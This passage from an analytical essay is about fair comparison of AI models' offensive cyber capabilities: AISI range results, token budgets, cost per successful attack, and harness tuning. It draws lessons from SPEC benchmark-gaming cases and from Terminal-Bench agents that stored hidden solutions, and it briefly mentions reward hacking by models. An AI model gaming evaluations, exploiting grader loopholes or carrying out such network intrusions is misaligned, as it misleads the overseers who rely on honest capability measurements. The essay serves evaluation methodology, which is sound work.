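The result is strong evidence that both Astra models, without safeguards, can take over a small, hardened network unaided when they start with a foothold and face no active defenders. It doesn't show that they could have broken in from outside or avoided detection by a security team. AISI says the result supports OpenAI's Critical rating, because one criterion for that rating is whether a model can devise and carry out a new attack on a hardened target given only a high-level goal. The setup error weakens that support somewhat, because it let the models bypass the outer defences.

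The error matters less for the comparison with GPT-5.6 Sol. If Sol had the same head start, it failed on an easier test than AISI had planned, and would probably have failed on the harder one too. Its failure doesn't prove that it lacks the ability, though. AISI notes that more time, more tokens or different prompting might have been enough. The success rates don't show which of the two Astra models is more capable, since both solved the range every time.

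A different starting point can reverse a ranking. Suppose model A breaks in from outside 90% of the time and, once inside, takes over the network 60% of the time, while the rates for model B are 50% and 90%. A then succeeds more often when both start outside (54% to 45%), but B succeeds more often when both start with a foothold inside the network (90% to 60%). AISI plans to test the two starting points separately in the next version of the range, which would reveal a difference like this.

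The lack of defenders can favour one model too. The Last Ones, an older AISI range, simulates a 32-step attack on a company network. AISI reports that a newer version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview completed it in 6 of 10 attempts and GPT-5.5 in 3 of 10. AISI acknowledges that its ranges at that time had no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alerts. A model that floods the network with scans therefore scores as well as one that moves quietly. These success rates don't show which model was noisier, so they are a poor guide to how the two would compare against a company with a security team.

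### Budget

AISI's paper *Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* compares seven models, released between August 2024 and February 2026, at different token budgets. They attempted the 32-step corporate attack and a seven-step attack on an industrial control system. Performance rose roughly in line with the logarithm of the budget and did not level off. For a budget of *N* tokens,

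*S*(*N*) ≈ *a* + *b* log₁₀ *N*,

so each tenfold increase in tokens adds about *b* to the score. Read as a proportional gain, the improvement of up to 59% between 10 million and 100 million tokens would take a model from 10 completed steps to about 16.

A score from a rising curve is a lower bound because an attacker with a larger budget can do everything that a smaller budget allows and then carry on. The result at 100 million tokens is a minimum for any attacker with at least that budget, but it doesn't limit what an attacker with a billion tokens could achieve. Extrapolating the curve doesn't give an upper bound either, because the success rate must level off at or below 100% and the curve doesn't show where.

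A flat curve is better evidence of a limit, provided the model could use the extra tokens. In a harness without compaction, the context window may fill long before the budget runs out, and a larger budget then adds nothing. AISI and Irregular accounted for this when they tested larger budgets on models released before and during November 2025. AISI raised its limit to 50 million tokens and added a compaction tool, while Irregular allowed 1,000 turns and handled the history similarly. Both older and newer models improved substantially.

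Scores on some tests level off early. On HealthBench, a medical benchmark, every model plateaued within the standard budget, according to The Decoder's *UK's AI Security Institute finds standard benchmarks systematically underestimate what AI agents can actually do*. AISI's explanation is that extra computation helps most when a model can check its own work, for instance by running an exploit. A low token limit is therefore likely to distort a cyber comparison more than a test of written biology advice.

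A fixed token limit restricts long tasks most. For 211 software tasks and 78 cyber tasks, AISI compared the fewest tokens any agent had needed to complete each task with the time it takes a human. Tasks that take humans longer generally needed more tokens, though the number varied a lot. With a small token budget, a new model that is better only at long tasks may score no higher than its predecessor, because neither can finish them.

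Two models' curves can also cross. Suppose A scores 62% and B scores 56% when both have 10 million tokens in the same harness. A gains 4 points from each tenfold increase in the budget, and B gains 16. At 100 million tokens, B leads by 72% to 66%. In general, if A leads by *d* points at a budget *N*₀ and B's curve is steeper, the curves meet at

*N*\* = *N*₀ × 10^(*d* / (*b*_B − *b*_A)).

Here *d* is 6 and the slopes differ by 12, so the two lines meet at about 32 million tokens. An evaluator who tests only at 10 million tokens would misjudge which model is more dangerous when a well-funded attacker uses it.

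The Decoder reports that newer models gained more from larger budgets than older ones did, which is some evidence that slopes differ in practice. But if the newer model is already ahead on a small budget, a steeper slope widens its lead, so a low limit understates the progress between generations without reversing the order. The curves can cross only if the model that trails on a small budget has the steeper one. That seems more likely with two models of similar age, where one works quickly and the other checks everything.

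Evaluators also have to choose what to make equal. A token limit penalises a model that writes long explanations of every step, and a turn limit favours one that packs several commands into each turn. With a dollar limit, the result depends partly on what the developers charge, and with a time limit, it depends on how fast their servers respond. GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra tied in the Zero Energy results, but a 24-hour limit would have given the newer model a clear lead. At least half of GPT-6.2 Astra's runs would still have succeeded, while more than half of GPT-6 Astra's would have run out of time.

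Runs with one large budget can also provide results for all the smaller ones. The evaluator lets each run continue up to the highest limit, records the tokens, hours and dollars used by the time it succeeds, and then counts how many runs would have succeeded under any lower limit. This works only if the harness doesn't show the model how much budget remains. A model shown a budget of 10 million tokens may skip checks that it would make with 100 million, so its early progress in a long run is a poor predictor of how it would do in a short one.

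### What a success costs

The TPC showed differences in spending by reporting a price with every speed, in dollars per transaction per second. The DebitCredit proposal included maintenance in its five-year cost. Shanley says vendors often quoted only part of a system's cost until the TPC required them to publish the total.

The first TPC-A system processed 33 transactions per second and cost about $840,000, or $25,500 per transaction per second. The fastest system ever tested cost about $18 million, or only $4,873 per transaction per second. A small bank with 30 transactions per second to process would have had no use for the faster system, even though it was five times cheaper by the TPC's measure.

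For a cyberattack, the natural unit is a success. If each independent attempt costs *c* and succeeds with probability *p*, an attacker needs 1/*p* attempts on average, so

expected cost per success = *c* / *p*.

At $20 an attempt and a 10% success rate, a success costs $200 on average. But there is a 35% chance that the first ten attempts all fail, and an attacker would need 22 attempts, or $440, for a 90% chance of at least one success. OpenAI suggests that evaluators consider the cost of a success as well as the success rate, because a low rate may still be serious if an attacker can afford to keep trying.

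Cost can also change which model looks more dangerous. If model A succeeds 62% of the time at $40 an attempt and model B succeeds 56% of the time at $12, a success costs about $65 on average with A and $21 with B. An official worried about a single attempt on a closely guarded target would care more about A's higher success rate. Criminals who attack thousands of companies would probably prefer B.

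Failed attempts often cost more than successful ones because they continue until the budget runs out. If a success costs *c*ₛ and a failure costs *c*_f, the formula becomes

expected cost per success = *c*ₛ + *c*_f × (1 − *p*) / *p*.

If a successful run costs $8, a failed run costs $30 and 40% of runs succeed, the expected cost per success is $53. Dividing $8 by 0.4 gives only $20, less than half the true figure, because it treats failed runs as if they also cost $8.

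The formula also assumes that each attempt has the same chance of success as the last. Suppose a model always breaks into one of ten target networks and never into the other nine. Its overall success rate is 10%, but repeated attempts don't help, because the model can break into one network for $20 and can't break into the rest at any price. Evaluators should therefore calculate the cost for each task before averaging across tasks. On a real network, a failed attempt may also alert the defenders and make the next one harder.

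Every completed Astra run in the Zero Energy test succeeded, so the cost per success is the cost per run. The median GPT-6 Astra run cost about two and a half times as much as the median GPT-6.2 Astra run, a difference that comparing success rates alone would miss. An attacker paying for many intrusions would also need to know the average cost. GPT-6.2 Astra's quickest run cost only about $50, but a few very long runs could push its average well above the $168 median.

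AISI first reported that Mythos Preview succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts on The Last Ones, and the newer version succeeded in 6 of 10. The expected number of attempts per success therefore fell from 3.3 to 1.7, which halves the expected cost of a success if the cost per attempt is the same, though ten attempts are too few to measure either rate well. If a model fails all ten attempts, its expected cost per success can't be calculated by dividing the cost per attempt by the observed success rate, which is zero. Such a model could still be dangerous, because its true success rate could be as high as 26% at 95% confidence. At $20 an attempt, a success could then cost as little as $77 on average.

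Just as the TPC includes maintenance in its prices, the price of an attack should also include renting computers to run the tools and the labour of building the harness. If the harness costs *F* and the attacker uses it for *n* successes, it adds *F*/*n* to the price of each. A harness that takes $15,000 of an engineer's time adds $1,500 to each of ten successes, but only $1.50 to each of 10,000. A large gang may therefore find it worthwhile to build a tuned harness that would be too expensive for a lone attacker.

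Dollar figures also go out of date when a developer changes its prices, and they don't apply to thieves who run stolen weights on their own hardware. Token counts are therefore a useful supplement. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run on Zero Energy used 73.1 million tokens.

### Tuning effort

An evaluator can give every model the same tools, starting point and budget and still favour one by spending more time tuning its harness. For its study of time horizons, METR spent two to three engineer-weeks tuning harnesses for two of the models and did lighter elicitation for the rest, according to Starace. METR treats the resulting estimates as reasonable lower bounds. That is fair for a single model, but subtracting one lower bound from another doesn't give a lower bound on the difference. If the two tuned models are close to their limits and the others are far below theirs, part of the measured gap comes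 from the extra tuning.

Starace doesn't say how much those weeks added to METR's estimates, but other work suggests elicitation can have a large effect. Starace cites a forecast by Pimpale and colleagues that distinguishes low from high elicitation. For Claude Sonnet 3.5 on SWE-bench Verified, the figures were 33% with low elicitation and 62.2% with high.

The TPC's first results were poorly optimised too, and Shanley says that vendors usually ran them for bragging rights. Vendors could publish better results as they learned, and buyers eventually had hundreds to choose from. With a dangerous capability evaluation, the first result may be the one that matters, because the developer uses it to decide whether to release the model. By then the engineers may have had years of practice with the previous model and only days with the new one, so the comparison would understate the progress between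 them. The comparison can also overstate progress if everyone is excited about the new model and nobody improves the old one's setup.

One remedy is to give each model the same number of engineer-hours, say 80, starting from the common harness rather than from A's, which already contains months of work on A. The order also matters, because engineers who spend two weeks on A and then two on B will apply what they learned from A to B. To balance this, two teams could each tune one model for 40 hours and then swap, or one team could alternate between the models every day.

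The same number of tuning hours won't always bring two models equally close to their limits. An evaluator can check this by plotting each model's score against tuning hours, much as AISI plots it against tokens. If model A stopped improving after 40 hours but model B gained three points in the last ten, B needs more time before the evaluator compares their tuned scores. The evaluator could instead keep tuning each model until ten more hours add less than one point. This comes closer to measuring what a tuned score should, but it makes the total hours unpredictable, and a noisy score can end the tuning too early.

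Automating the tuning makes equal effort easier to define. A process like the one in *Harness Self-Evolution* would let evaluators run the same tuning program with the same amount of computation for each model. However, the program itself relies on a model, and a Claude model may write better instructions for another Claude model than for a GPT model. Running the process twice, with tuning models from different companies, would show whether this affects the results.

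Whether people or programs do the tuning, the development tasks must be separate from the scored tasks and should be just as long and difficult. Engineers who tune the harness on 20-minute exercises will probably not discover that a model loses its notes after ten hours.

Advice from a model's developer also counts as tuning effort, though it is easier to overlook. OpenAI gives outside evaluators specific guidance on getting the strongest performance from its models, which may save them days of trial and error. If evaluators have such guidance for model A but not for model B, spending 80 hours on each doesn't treat the models equally. Evaluators should ask both developers for the same kind of help before tuning begins, and allow extra time for a model whose developer provides none.

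## Separating fair tuning from tuning to the test

Engineers who spend 80 hours tuning a harness can raise a model's score by making the harness better at the kind of task the test represents, or better only at the tasks in the test. The second kind of gain would not carry over to a real attack, and in a comparison it favours the model whose engineers knew the test best. Compiler writers have argued about this difference since SPEC's first benchmark suite.

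### matrix300: a sound technique and a weak test

SPEC's 1989 suite had ten programs. One of them, matrix300, only multiplied large matrices and spent 99% of its running time on a single line of code, according to the textbook supplement *The Difficulty with Kernel Benchmarks*.

A program that multiplies two 300-by-300 matrices directly combines each row of the first with every column of the second, so it reads the whole second matrix 300 times. At eight bytes per number, that matrix takes up 720,000 bytes, more than most workstations of the time could hold in their cache, the processor's small, fast memory. By the time the program needs a number again, other numbers have replaced it in the cache, and the processor has to wait for the much slower main memory.

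Cache blocking reorders the work. The program divides the matrices into tiles of, say, 30 by 30 numbers, loads a few into the cache and finishes the multiplications that involve them before loading more. It still does 27 million multiplications, but reads the second matrix from main memory about 10 times instead of 300.

Kuck & Associates sold a preprocessor, KAP, that made this change automatically by rewriting Fortran programs before compilation. Slater (1992), in an editorial for the trade journal Microprocessor Report, put the gain on matrix300 at as much as tenfold. Few other programs in the suite benefited. On one IBM workstation, a compiler that used blocking made matrix300 more than nine times as fast but had essentially no effect on eight of the other nine programs.

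The average still rose. SPEC uses the geometric mean, which is the *n*th root of the product of the *n* programs' scores, so making one program *k* times as fast multiplies the average by *k*^(1/*n*). A ninefold speedup on one program raises the average of all ten by about 25%, and the average of the six floating-point programs by about 44%.

SPEC left matrix300 out of its 1992 suite, and the floating-point score of IBM's fastest system fell from 160.9 to 93.6. Slater attributes the drop mainly to the missing program, but the suite's nine new floating-point programs probably account for some of it. Case's *Updated SPEC Benchmarks Released* (1992) reports that one IBM machine's floating-point score was 40% lower on the new suite, while a Sun machine's was only 17% lower. The ratio of IBM's score to Sun's was therefore about 1.4 times as high on the old suite, which could have changed a buyer's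 decision.

Several vendors had bought or developed this technology to raise their matrix300 scores, but Case considered it legitimate because blocking speeds up many real programs. The weakness was in the test, which gave one easily improved calculation a tenth of the weight. SPEC had included matrix300 to test the memory system, and blocking removed most of the memory traffic. Matrix300's input data was also written into the program, so an aggressive compiler could have worked out much of the answer before the program ran. In the 1992 suite, SPEC put the input data for every program in separate files.

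An AI evaluation can have the same weakness. An attacker could reasonably have a tool that tries common default passwords. But if the tool gets the model into eight of the 20 servers in a test, and such passwords are much rarer on real networks, the model's score will overstate the danger. The evaluator should use a more representative mix of servers rather than ban the tool.

### eqntott: a few lines worth 20%

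Another program, eqntott, converted logical equations into truth tables. SPEC's account of the case, *An Example of Benchmark Obsolescence* (Weicker, 1995), reports that the program spent 79% to 85% of its time in one short routine. The routine compared two lists of 16-bit numbers, treating every 2 as a 0 and stopping at the first difference. Processors of the time could handle 32 or 64 bits at once, so a compiler could speed up the routine by loading two or four numbers together.

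In the autumn of 1995, an optimisation of this kind raised Intel's SPECint92 scores by 15% to 18%, according to an Intel press release (1996). In a newsgroup post, *Re: Windows 95*, Mashey (1996) put the gain at about 20%. SPECint92 is an average of six programs' scores, so a gain of 15% to 18% from eqntott alone means that eqntott ran about 2.3 to 2.7 times as fast.

Andy Glew, an Intel engineer who had worked on the optimisation, defended it publicly in *EQNTOTT Vectors of 16 bit Numbers* (Glew, 1995). He argued that it could help any program that works through lists of 8-bit or 16-bit numbers, and said Digital had used it first. He thought some of the earlier changes to eqntott were worse, such as rearranging its "if" statements in ways that only a trial run could justify.

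Mashey had no objection to a general optimisation of that kind, but everything he had seen suggested that compilers were matching eqntott's code very precisely. Microprocessor Report described Intel's compiler similarly in January 1996, saying that it searched for sequences found in that program and replaced them with Intel's hand-optimised assembly code. Glew defended the idea, but the critics objected to how narrowly the compiler applied it.

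The replacement code was also wrong because it left out necessary operations, but it passed the benchmark's checks because it still produced the right answer on SPEC's input data. Motorola grew suspicious of the high eqntott score and investigated, and Intel cooperated by supplying its compiled programs. After Motorola found the faulty routine, Intel apologised and said the error had inflated its SPECint92 scores by about 10%.

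It is less clear whether a correct version would have broken SPEC's rules. Microprocessor Report called such optimisations legal and widespread. Weicker quotes a rule against "software designed specifically for any of the SPEC benchmark releases", but also records disagreement within SPEC over whether to rule on particular optimisations at all. He adds that an unusually high score is a reason for suspicion but not proof of wrongdoing.

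Weicker suggests asking whether the optimisation produces correct code for every program, and whether it also speeds up programs that are similar but not identical to the benchmark. A tester can check by writing a near-copy of the benchmark and examining what the compiler does with it. Glaeser (1996), in *EQNTOTT-specific optimizers revisited*, announced two such tests. One used a wider range of input values than eqntott does, and the other changed where the lists began in memory. A compiler that relied on peculiarities of the benchmark would fail them.

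SPEC had already left eqntott out of its 1995 suite. Weicker concluded that programs with so much of their running time in one small part of their code make poor benchmarks, and that changing the programs from time to time gives vendors less reason to target them.

### Intel's compiler in 2024

SPEC faced the problem again almost three decades later. Tom's Hardware's *Industry group invalidates 2,600 official Intel CPU benchmarks* reports that in 2024 SPEC added a note to more than 2,600 published results, most of them for servers with Intel's Sapphire Rapids processors. In the note, SPEC ruled that Intel's compiler had used "a priori knowledge of the SPEC code and dataset" to make an optimisation with narrow applicability for xalancbmk, a program that converts XML documents into HTML and other formats. SPEC left the marked results in its database as a historical record but stopped publishing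 new ones that used the optimisation.

Tom's Hardware cites an estimate that the optimisation could raise the overall integer score by 9%. The score averages ten programs, so xalancbmk would have to run about 2.4 times as fast to produce that gain alone. ServeTheHome's *Impact of Intel Compiler Optimizations on SPEC CPU2017 Example* also suggests a large effect on xalancbmk. It compares an older server with one that had newer, slightly faster Intel processors and was tested with a compiler that no longer had the optimisation. The server with the newer processors was faster on nine of the ten programs but markedly slower on xalancbmk. The servers came from different manufacturers, but that is unlikely to explain a large loss on only one program.

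One of the marked results belongs to the server maker xFusion, which tested its own machine with Intel's compiler. xFusion reported only a base score, but the base rules on compiler options couldn't exclude an optimisation built into the compiler. A common harness could have the same flaw. An evaluator may use it identically for every task and every model without knowing that the harness's developers wrote part of it for a few of those tasks.

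### Mashey's scale

Mashey's post also set out seven kinds of tuning, in order from sensible to dishonest. The right-hand column suggests what each might look like in a harness for cyber tests:

| Step | Compiler | Harness |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Switch on ordinary optimisation | Use the default settings |
| 2 | Study the program and choose options with care | Study practice runs and adjust limits and tools |
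| 3 | Use the benchmark to find and fix general weaknesses in the compiler | Repair a tool that practice runs show to be cutting off long outputs |
| 4 | Add an option because of the benchmark, though other programs can use it | Add a reader for a common file format because the test contains it |
| 5 | Add an optimisation that does little for any other program | Add advice that fits a few of the test's servers and hardly any others |
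| 6 | Recognise the benchmark itself | Look up the task's name and supply a stored answer |
| 7 | Produce wrong code that the benchmark doesn't expose | Use a shortcut that would fail on a real network but passes the test's checks |

Mashey says everybody does step 3 and that it is good when the weaknesses also affect other programs. He put the eqntott optimisation at step 5, and Intel's faulty version also fits step 7. He explicitly excluded matrix300 from step 5 because a general improvement in compilers defeated it. SPEC's note on xalancbmk suggests at least step 5 but doesn't describe how the compiler identified the code, so outsiders can't tell whether the optimisation went beyond step 5.

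His other examples come from older tests. One compiler for Intel's i860 processor was tuned to Dhrystone, which spends much of its time copying a 30-character string. The compiler padded the string to 32 characters and copied it with four instructions, which made the Dhrystone score 30% to 40% higher than it should have been. The method was safe but seldom applied to other programs, so it belongs at step 5. At step 6, a Fortran compiler searched a program for the word "DONGARRA", the surname of one of Linpack's authors. If it found the word, it treated the program as Linpack and produced perfect code for it.

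Some harness developers have also reached step 6. Terminal-Bench's *leaderboard integrity update* reports that OpenBlock had stored encrypted solutions inside its agent, OB-1. It also reports that QuantFlow had uploaded each task's test files along with its agent, Pilot; QuantFlow said the upload was an accident. Terminal-Bench removed both agents from its leaderboard. It treats giving an agent task-specific information as cheating by the submitter, and distinguishes this from reward hacking, in which the model finds a loophole during the run.

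Mashey admitted that the line between steps 5 and 6 was fuzzy. His scale is useful for discussing a disputed optimisation, but a committee that has to accept or reject a result needs something more definite.

### SPEC's tests for a benchmark special

SPEC made its rules more explicit for the 2026 suites. It defines a benchmark special as a method tuned so narrowly to a SPEC program that it "does not reasonably apply" to independently written code in real use. The definition includes "magic numbers", which are constants built into the method. SPEC gives four tests, labelled A to D.

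Test A checks whether a method uses forbidden knowledge. A method is a special if a benchmark's name, file path or other identifying detail triggers it. It is also a special if the compiler contains parts of the benchmark's code, input or output, or if the method depends on information that someone could only have obtained from the benchmark before compiling it.

Under Test B, a method is not a special if it can take effect on at least one independently written piece of real-world code and improves that code's performance by more than 1.75%. The tester runs the code ten times with the method on and ten times with it off, and compares the medians.

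If a method meets only one of these tests, that test decides the matter. If it meets both or neither, SPEC turns to tests C and D, which require judgement. Test C lists signs that a method is a special, such as conditions so specific that ordinary programs would not meet them. Test D lists signs that it isn't, such as its acceptance into a community-run compiler. A magic number counts in the method's favour if a similar value would be nearly optimal for some real program. The method's developers can't use a program they tailored to resemble the benchmark as evidence.

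Cache blocking would easily pass test B, so these tests would have allowed it even though matrix300 would still have inflated the average. A general optimisation for lists of 16-bit numbers could also pass, but a routine that responded only to eqntott's own code would probably fail. For xalancbmk, SPEC's finding of prior knowledge would count under test A. If Intel could also show a sufficient gain on one independent program, both tests would apply and the committee would have to use its judgement. Intel and its rival AMD both sit on SPEC's CPU committee.

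Test B is easy to meet because one program is enough. A vendor could try a method on thousands of programs and present the only one it helped. The signs in test C give SPEC some protection against this, but only if somebody has also shown that the method meets test A.

SPEC allows "flag mining", in which a tester tries many combinations of compiler options on the benchmark and keeps the fastest. This uses information from the benchmark, but SPEC makes an exception and doesn't count it as prior knowledge. The exception makes sense for compilers because the options already exist for other programs and anyone can repeat the chosen combination.

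Searching for the settings that score best is riskier with a harness than with a compiler, because a harness includes prompts, and a prompt can contain anything, including the answer. Trying five limits on the length of tool output resembles flag mining, the search for the compiler flags that score best, but trying 500 versions of a prompt does not. Evaluators could allow a search over numerical settings and general features, provided that the search uses practice tasks and a new run confirms the result.

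### Two questions for a harness

The first question, adapted from test A, is whether the harness contains answers or recognises particular tasks. A reviewer can search its prompts, tools and memory files for task names, server addresses, passwords and expected outputs. This search won't find everything, as OpenBlock's encrypted solutions show, so the reviewer should also see the harness's version history and know who had access to the tasks. If an engineer added a surprisingly apt instruction the day after reading the solutions, that timing is better evidence of tuning to the test than the instruction's wording.

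Evaluators can check for tuning to the test without reading the code by using near-copies of the tasks, like the programs Weicker and Glaeser describe. For the practice web shop, an evaluator could change the server's address and the secret string and move the flaw from the login page to the search box. A harness with a stored answer would submit the old string. A lower score on the near-copies could also mean that they are harder or that the model remembers the originals from training, so the evaluator should run both versions with and without the suspect component. If the component raises the score from 6 to 14 out of 20 on the originals but leaves it at 6 on the copies, difficulty and the model's memory can't easily explain the difference.

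The second question comes from test B: does each component help on tasks its authors never saw? For a component *c* and a set of tasks *T*,

gain(*c*, *T*) = *S*(M, H with *c*) − *S*(M, H without *c*), with both scores measured on *T*.

A harness component that adds 9 points on the scored tasks but only 2 on comparable new ones has probably been fitted to the test, and 2 points is the better estimate of how much it helps on other tasks.

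There is some evidence that this happens in *harness evolution*, automated tuning in which a model repeatedly revises the harness. *Rethinking the Evaluation of Harness Evolution for Agents* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) split 89 command-line tasks into 45 for tuning, 10 for choosing the best version and 34 for the final test. The average final-test score across three models was 63.2% both before and after tuning. Claude Opus 4.6 gained 1.2 percentage points and GPT-5.4 mini lost 1.4, each a difference of about one success in 68 attempts.

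This result is weaker evidence of severe overfitting than Wang and colleagues suggest. When they tuned and tested on the same tasks, the average success rate on a single attempt rose by only about 2 points, from 67.6% to 69.7%, so there was little gain to lose on other tasks. Thirty-four tasks are also too few to rule out a modest improvement. Wang and colleagues themselves offer another explanation, that a command line and a basic prompt may already be enough for most of the tasks these models can solve.

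Comparing a tuned harness with simple retries gives clearer evidence. When Wang and colleagues gave each model five attempts with the original harness and used the tasks' own tests to pick out a success, the average score reached 82.0%. Earlier studies had often reported gains from harness evolution without giving the untuned harness the same number of attempts. Before crediting a gain to a new component, an evaluator should check whether using the same budget for retries would do as well.

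Other work has found gains that carry over. The harness that *HarnessCompass* developed with GPT-5.4 raised Claude Sonnet 4.6's score by 8 points on the tasks used for tuning and by 3.4 points on the rest. The overall averages imply that the tuning set was only about a tenth of the tasks, so chance could explain much of the difference between the two gains. *MemoHarness* (2026) tested harnesses on six suites outside the benchmark they were tuned on. Some of the gains carried over, but the results on LawBench, a legal test, were mixed.

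Some tuning methods can make overfitting less likely. In *HarnessOpt-Bench* (2026), models revise a harness inside a controlled environment that keeps the final test tasks out of reach and saves every version for later inspection. Across 111 runs, larger gains on the unseen tasks correlated with broader changes to the harness but not with detailed study of failed runs, though this doesn't show that the broader changes caused the gains. *Multi-Task Self-Evolving Harnesses with the Agent as Its Own Optimizer* (2026) draws every batch of tuning tasks from five benchmarks in different fields, so that a change has to work for all of them. For a cyber harness, the equivalent would be to mix web, network and cryptography tasks from several sources.

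SPEC's 1.75% threshold doesn't transfer to model evaluations, because a model's success rate is much noisier than a program's running time. Running times are fairly stable, so ten runs can reveal a small difference. With a success rate near 50%, an evaluator would need about 6,300 independent attempts with a component and as many without it to distinguish a gain of 1.75 percentage points from chance at 95% confidence. A gain of 10 points would take about 190 attempts each way. Using the same tasks with and without the component lowers these numbers somewhat, but small gains will often remain unproven. Reporting each component's estimated gain with its uncertainty would be more honest than requiring every component to pass a fixed threshold.

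The new tasks must also be ones the component could help with. No optimisation speeds up all code, so SPEC lets a vendor demonstrate one on code that suits it. Likewise, a component that manages long histories should be tested on long tasks, chosen by someone other than its developers.

### Three components under the tests

Suppose engineers tuning a harness for model A add three components. The first compacts the history once it reaches 150,000 tokens. The second is a general hint: "List the services running on a target before attacking it, and try any password you find on other accounts." The third tells the model to check whether a shop's image-upload form accepts program files. The engineers wrote the third component after reading the solutions, which showed that three of the 20 test servers have this flaw.

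Compaction passes the first question because it contains nothing about the tasks. To answer the second, the evaluator runs new tasks that go past 150,000 tokens, with and without compaction. The threshold is a magic number, so it needs its own check. If compaction helps at 150,000 tokens but not at 140,000 or 160,000, the engineers may have picked a value that happens to keep one crucial file in the context. If any threshold from 100,000 to 200,000 works about equally well, there is little reason to worry that the value was tuned to the test. The instructions for writing the summary also need checking, because some, such as "keep the contents of backup.txt", may be specific to the test rather than general advice like "keep all passwords".

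The hint about services and passwords could come from any introductory course on security testing. If the engineers wrote it without seeing the scored tasks, it passes on the first question. It may still help more on this test than elsewhere, for instance if eight of the 20 servers reuse passwords. Testing it on new tasks from another source would show whether it does. Even if the hint passes, it belongs in the tuned setup.

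The hint about upload forms is the hardest to catch, because it contains no task name or answer that a text search could find. It might also help on new tasks, since real websites have this flaw. Under SPEC's scheme, it would meet test A, because the engineers got it from the solutions, and perhaps test B. Meeting both would leave the decision to judgement. When comparing models, the evaluator should remove the hint. If it let model A solve all three servers, it would add 15 points to that model's score, more than enough to reverse a six-point gap. Giving model B the same hint would make the comparison more equal, but both scores would then overstate how well the models find such flaws unaided.

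The engineers could legitimately have given the model a similar instruction in another way. If a public guide to attacking web shops listed 30 common flaws, including this one, they could have given the model the whole guide. The model would then have had to work out which of the 30 applied, as an attacker would.

### An attacker with one target

SPEC bans specials because customers don't buy computers to run SPEC's programs. But an attacker may care about only one target. A gang planning to hack a particular hospital could spend months building tools for that hospital's software, even if they were useless anywhere else. A ban on narrow tuning could therefore make a worst-case estimate too low.

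Wang and colleagues found that tuning to a single task can raise scores a great deal. They used ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar games whose rules and goals the player has to discover. In one condition, the model kept retrying a game with a fixed harness. In the other, it could also revise its own memory, tools and instructions as it played. Both conditions allowed up to 2,000 actions. Revising the harness raised the average score from 43.3 to 77.5 for Claude Opus 4.8 and from 21.1 to 38.2 for GPT-5.6 Terra. In one game, GPT-5.6 Terra's score went from 11.8 to 100. The models wrote tools for particular problems, such as one that compares successive screens.

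The models learned all this by playing, so they used nothing that another player would lack. But games are only a rough guide to cyberattacks, because they give steady feedback. On the command-line tasks, where the models had no test results to learn from, fitting the harness to each task did no better on average than sampling several attempts and letting the model choose one (71.8% against 72.3%). An attacker usually gets more feedback than in those tasks but less than in a game. For example, attackers can see whether a login worked, but nobody tells them when they are working on the wrong server.

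For a claim about worst-case capability, narrow tuning should therefore be legitimate if it uses only knowledge the attacker would have. NIST, the American standards agency, draws a similar line in its work on cheating in AI evaluations. It calls it *solution contamination* when an agent solves a task with information beyond what the evaluators intended and what the realistic setting would offer. An outside attacker could scan the network, read the manuals and practise on a copy of the same software, but could not read the evaluator's solution or the grading program.

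The boundary between fair tuning and tuning to the test depends on which attacker the test is meant to simulate. A former employee might know which server has the upload flaw, so the hint from the solutions would be realistic. But the test would then show only whether the model can exploit a flaw it has been told about, not whether it can find one. The evaluator has to describe the attacker before tuning starts, because afterwards it would be easy to invent one who knew whatever the engineers had used.

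A test server also only stands in for the systems attackers would target. Tools built for it are relevant only if attackers could build equally good ones for their own targets. The evaluator should therefore test how well the tuning process works on new targets, rather than test the finished tools. For example, the evaluator could give a team five servers it has never seen, the information an outsider could gather, and a week per server to build whatever tools it likes. If the team works equally hard with both models and breaks into four servers with model A but one with model B, that is some evidence that A would be more useful to a patient attacker, though five servers are too few to settle the matter.

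Developers who want a low score have a reason to misuse the rules against specials by objecting that every effective component was tuned to the test. In a controlled comparison, evaluators can reasonably leave out a component of doubtful origin, provided that both models lose it. For a worst-case claim, they should keep the component unless someone can identify the knowledge behind it that an attacker couldn't have obtained, and they should report the score with and without it.

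## Running the comparison and analysing the results

Once evaluators have prepared the harnesses, they have to decide which models to run in which harnesses, and how many times. Zhang and colleagues consider two designs valid. In a locked-harness design, every model runs in one harness that the evaluators specify. In a factorial design, every model runs in every harness, which produces a grid of scores. The smallest grid they accept has two models and two harnesses, with the same task order, computing environment, scoring script, model settings and stopping rules in every cell.

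A locked harness makes a long series of comparisons affordable, because each new model needs only one set of runs to be compared with every earlier model tested the same way. But the ranking holds only for that harness. A grid with three harnesses shows whether the ranking changes, at about three times the cost. At the median costs of the Zero Energy runs, twelve attempts by each Astra model would cost about $7,200 in one harness and $21,500 in three. The larger sum is modest for a decision about releasing a model, but an institute that tests dozens of models might reserve the grid for models with similar scores.

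### Splitting the variance

Suppose evaluators run models A and B, with refusals removed, in three harnesses:

| | Harness 1 | Harness 2 | Harness 3 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 50 | 62 | 58 | 56.7 |
| Model B | 56 | 55 | 51 | 54.0 |
| Average | 53.0 | 58.5 | 54.5 | 55.3 |

B leads by 6 points in harness 1, and A leads by 7 in each of the others. To see how much of this variation comes from the models and how much from the harnesses, split each score into four parts:

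*S*(M, H) = *μ* + *α*_M + *β*_H + *γ*_MH.

Here *μ* is the average of the whole grid, 55.3. The model effect *α* is a model's average minus *μ*, which is +1.3 for A. The harness effect *β* is a harness's average minus *μ*, which is −2.3 for harness 1. These three add up to a predicted score of 54.3 for A in harness 1. A actually scores 50, and the interaction *γ* is the remaining −4.3.

Squaring the effects of each kind and averaging them over the six cells gives three variances, which add up to the total variance of 16.6:

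| Part | Variance | Share | What makes it large |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | 1.8 | 11% | One model does better on average over the harnesses |
| Harness | 5.4 | 33% | Some harnesses raise or lower both models' scores |
| Interaction | 9.4 | 57% | Some harnesses suit one model better than the other |

The harness effect cancels out when two models run in the same harness:

*S*(A, H) − *S*(B, H) = (*α*_A − *α*_B) + (*γ*_AH − *γ*_BH).

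So a large harness effect doesn't distort a locked comparison, but a large interaction between model and harness can reverse its result. In harness 1, A would lead by 2.7 points on the model effects alone, but the interaction shifts the difference by 8.7 points in B's favour, so B leads by 6.

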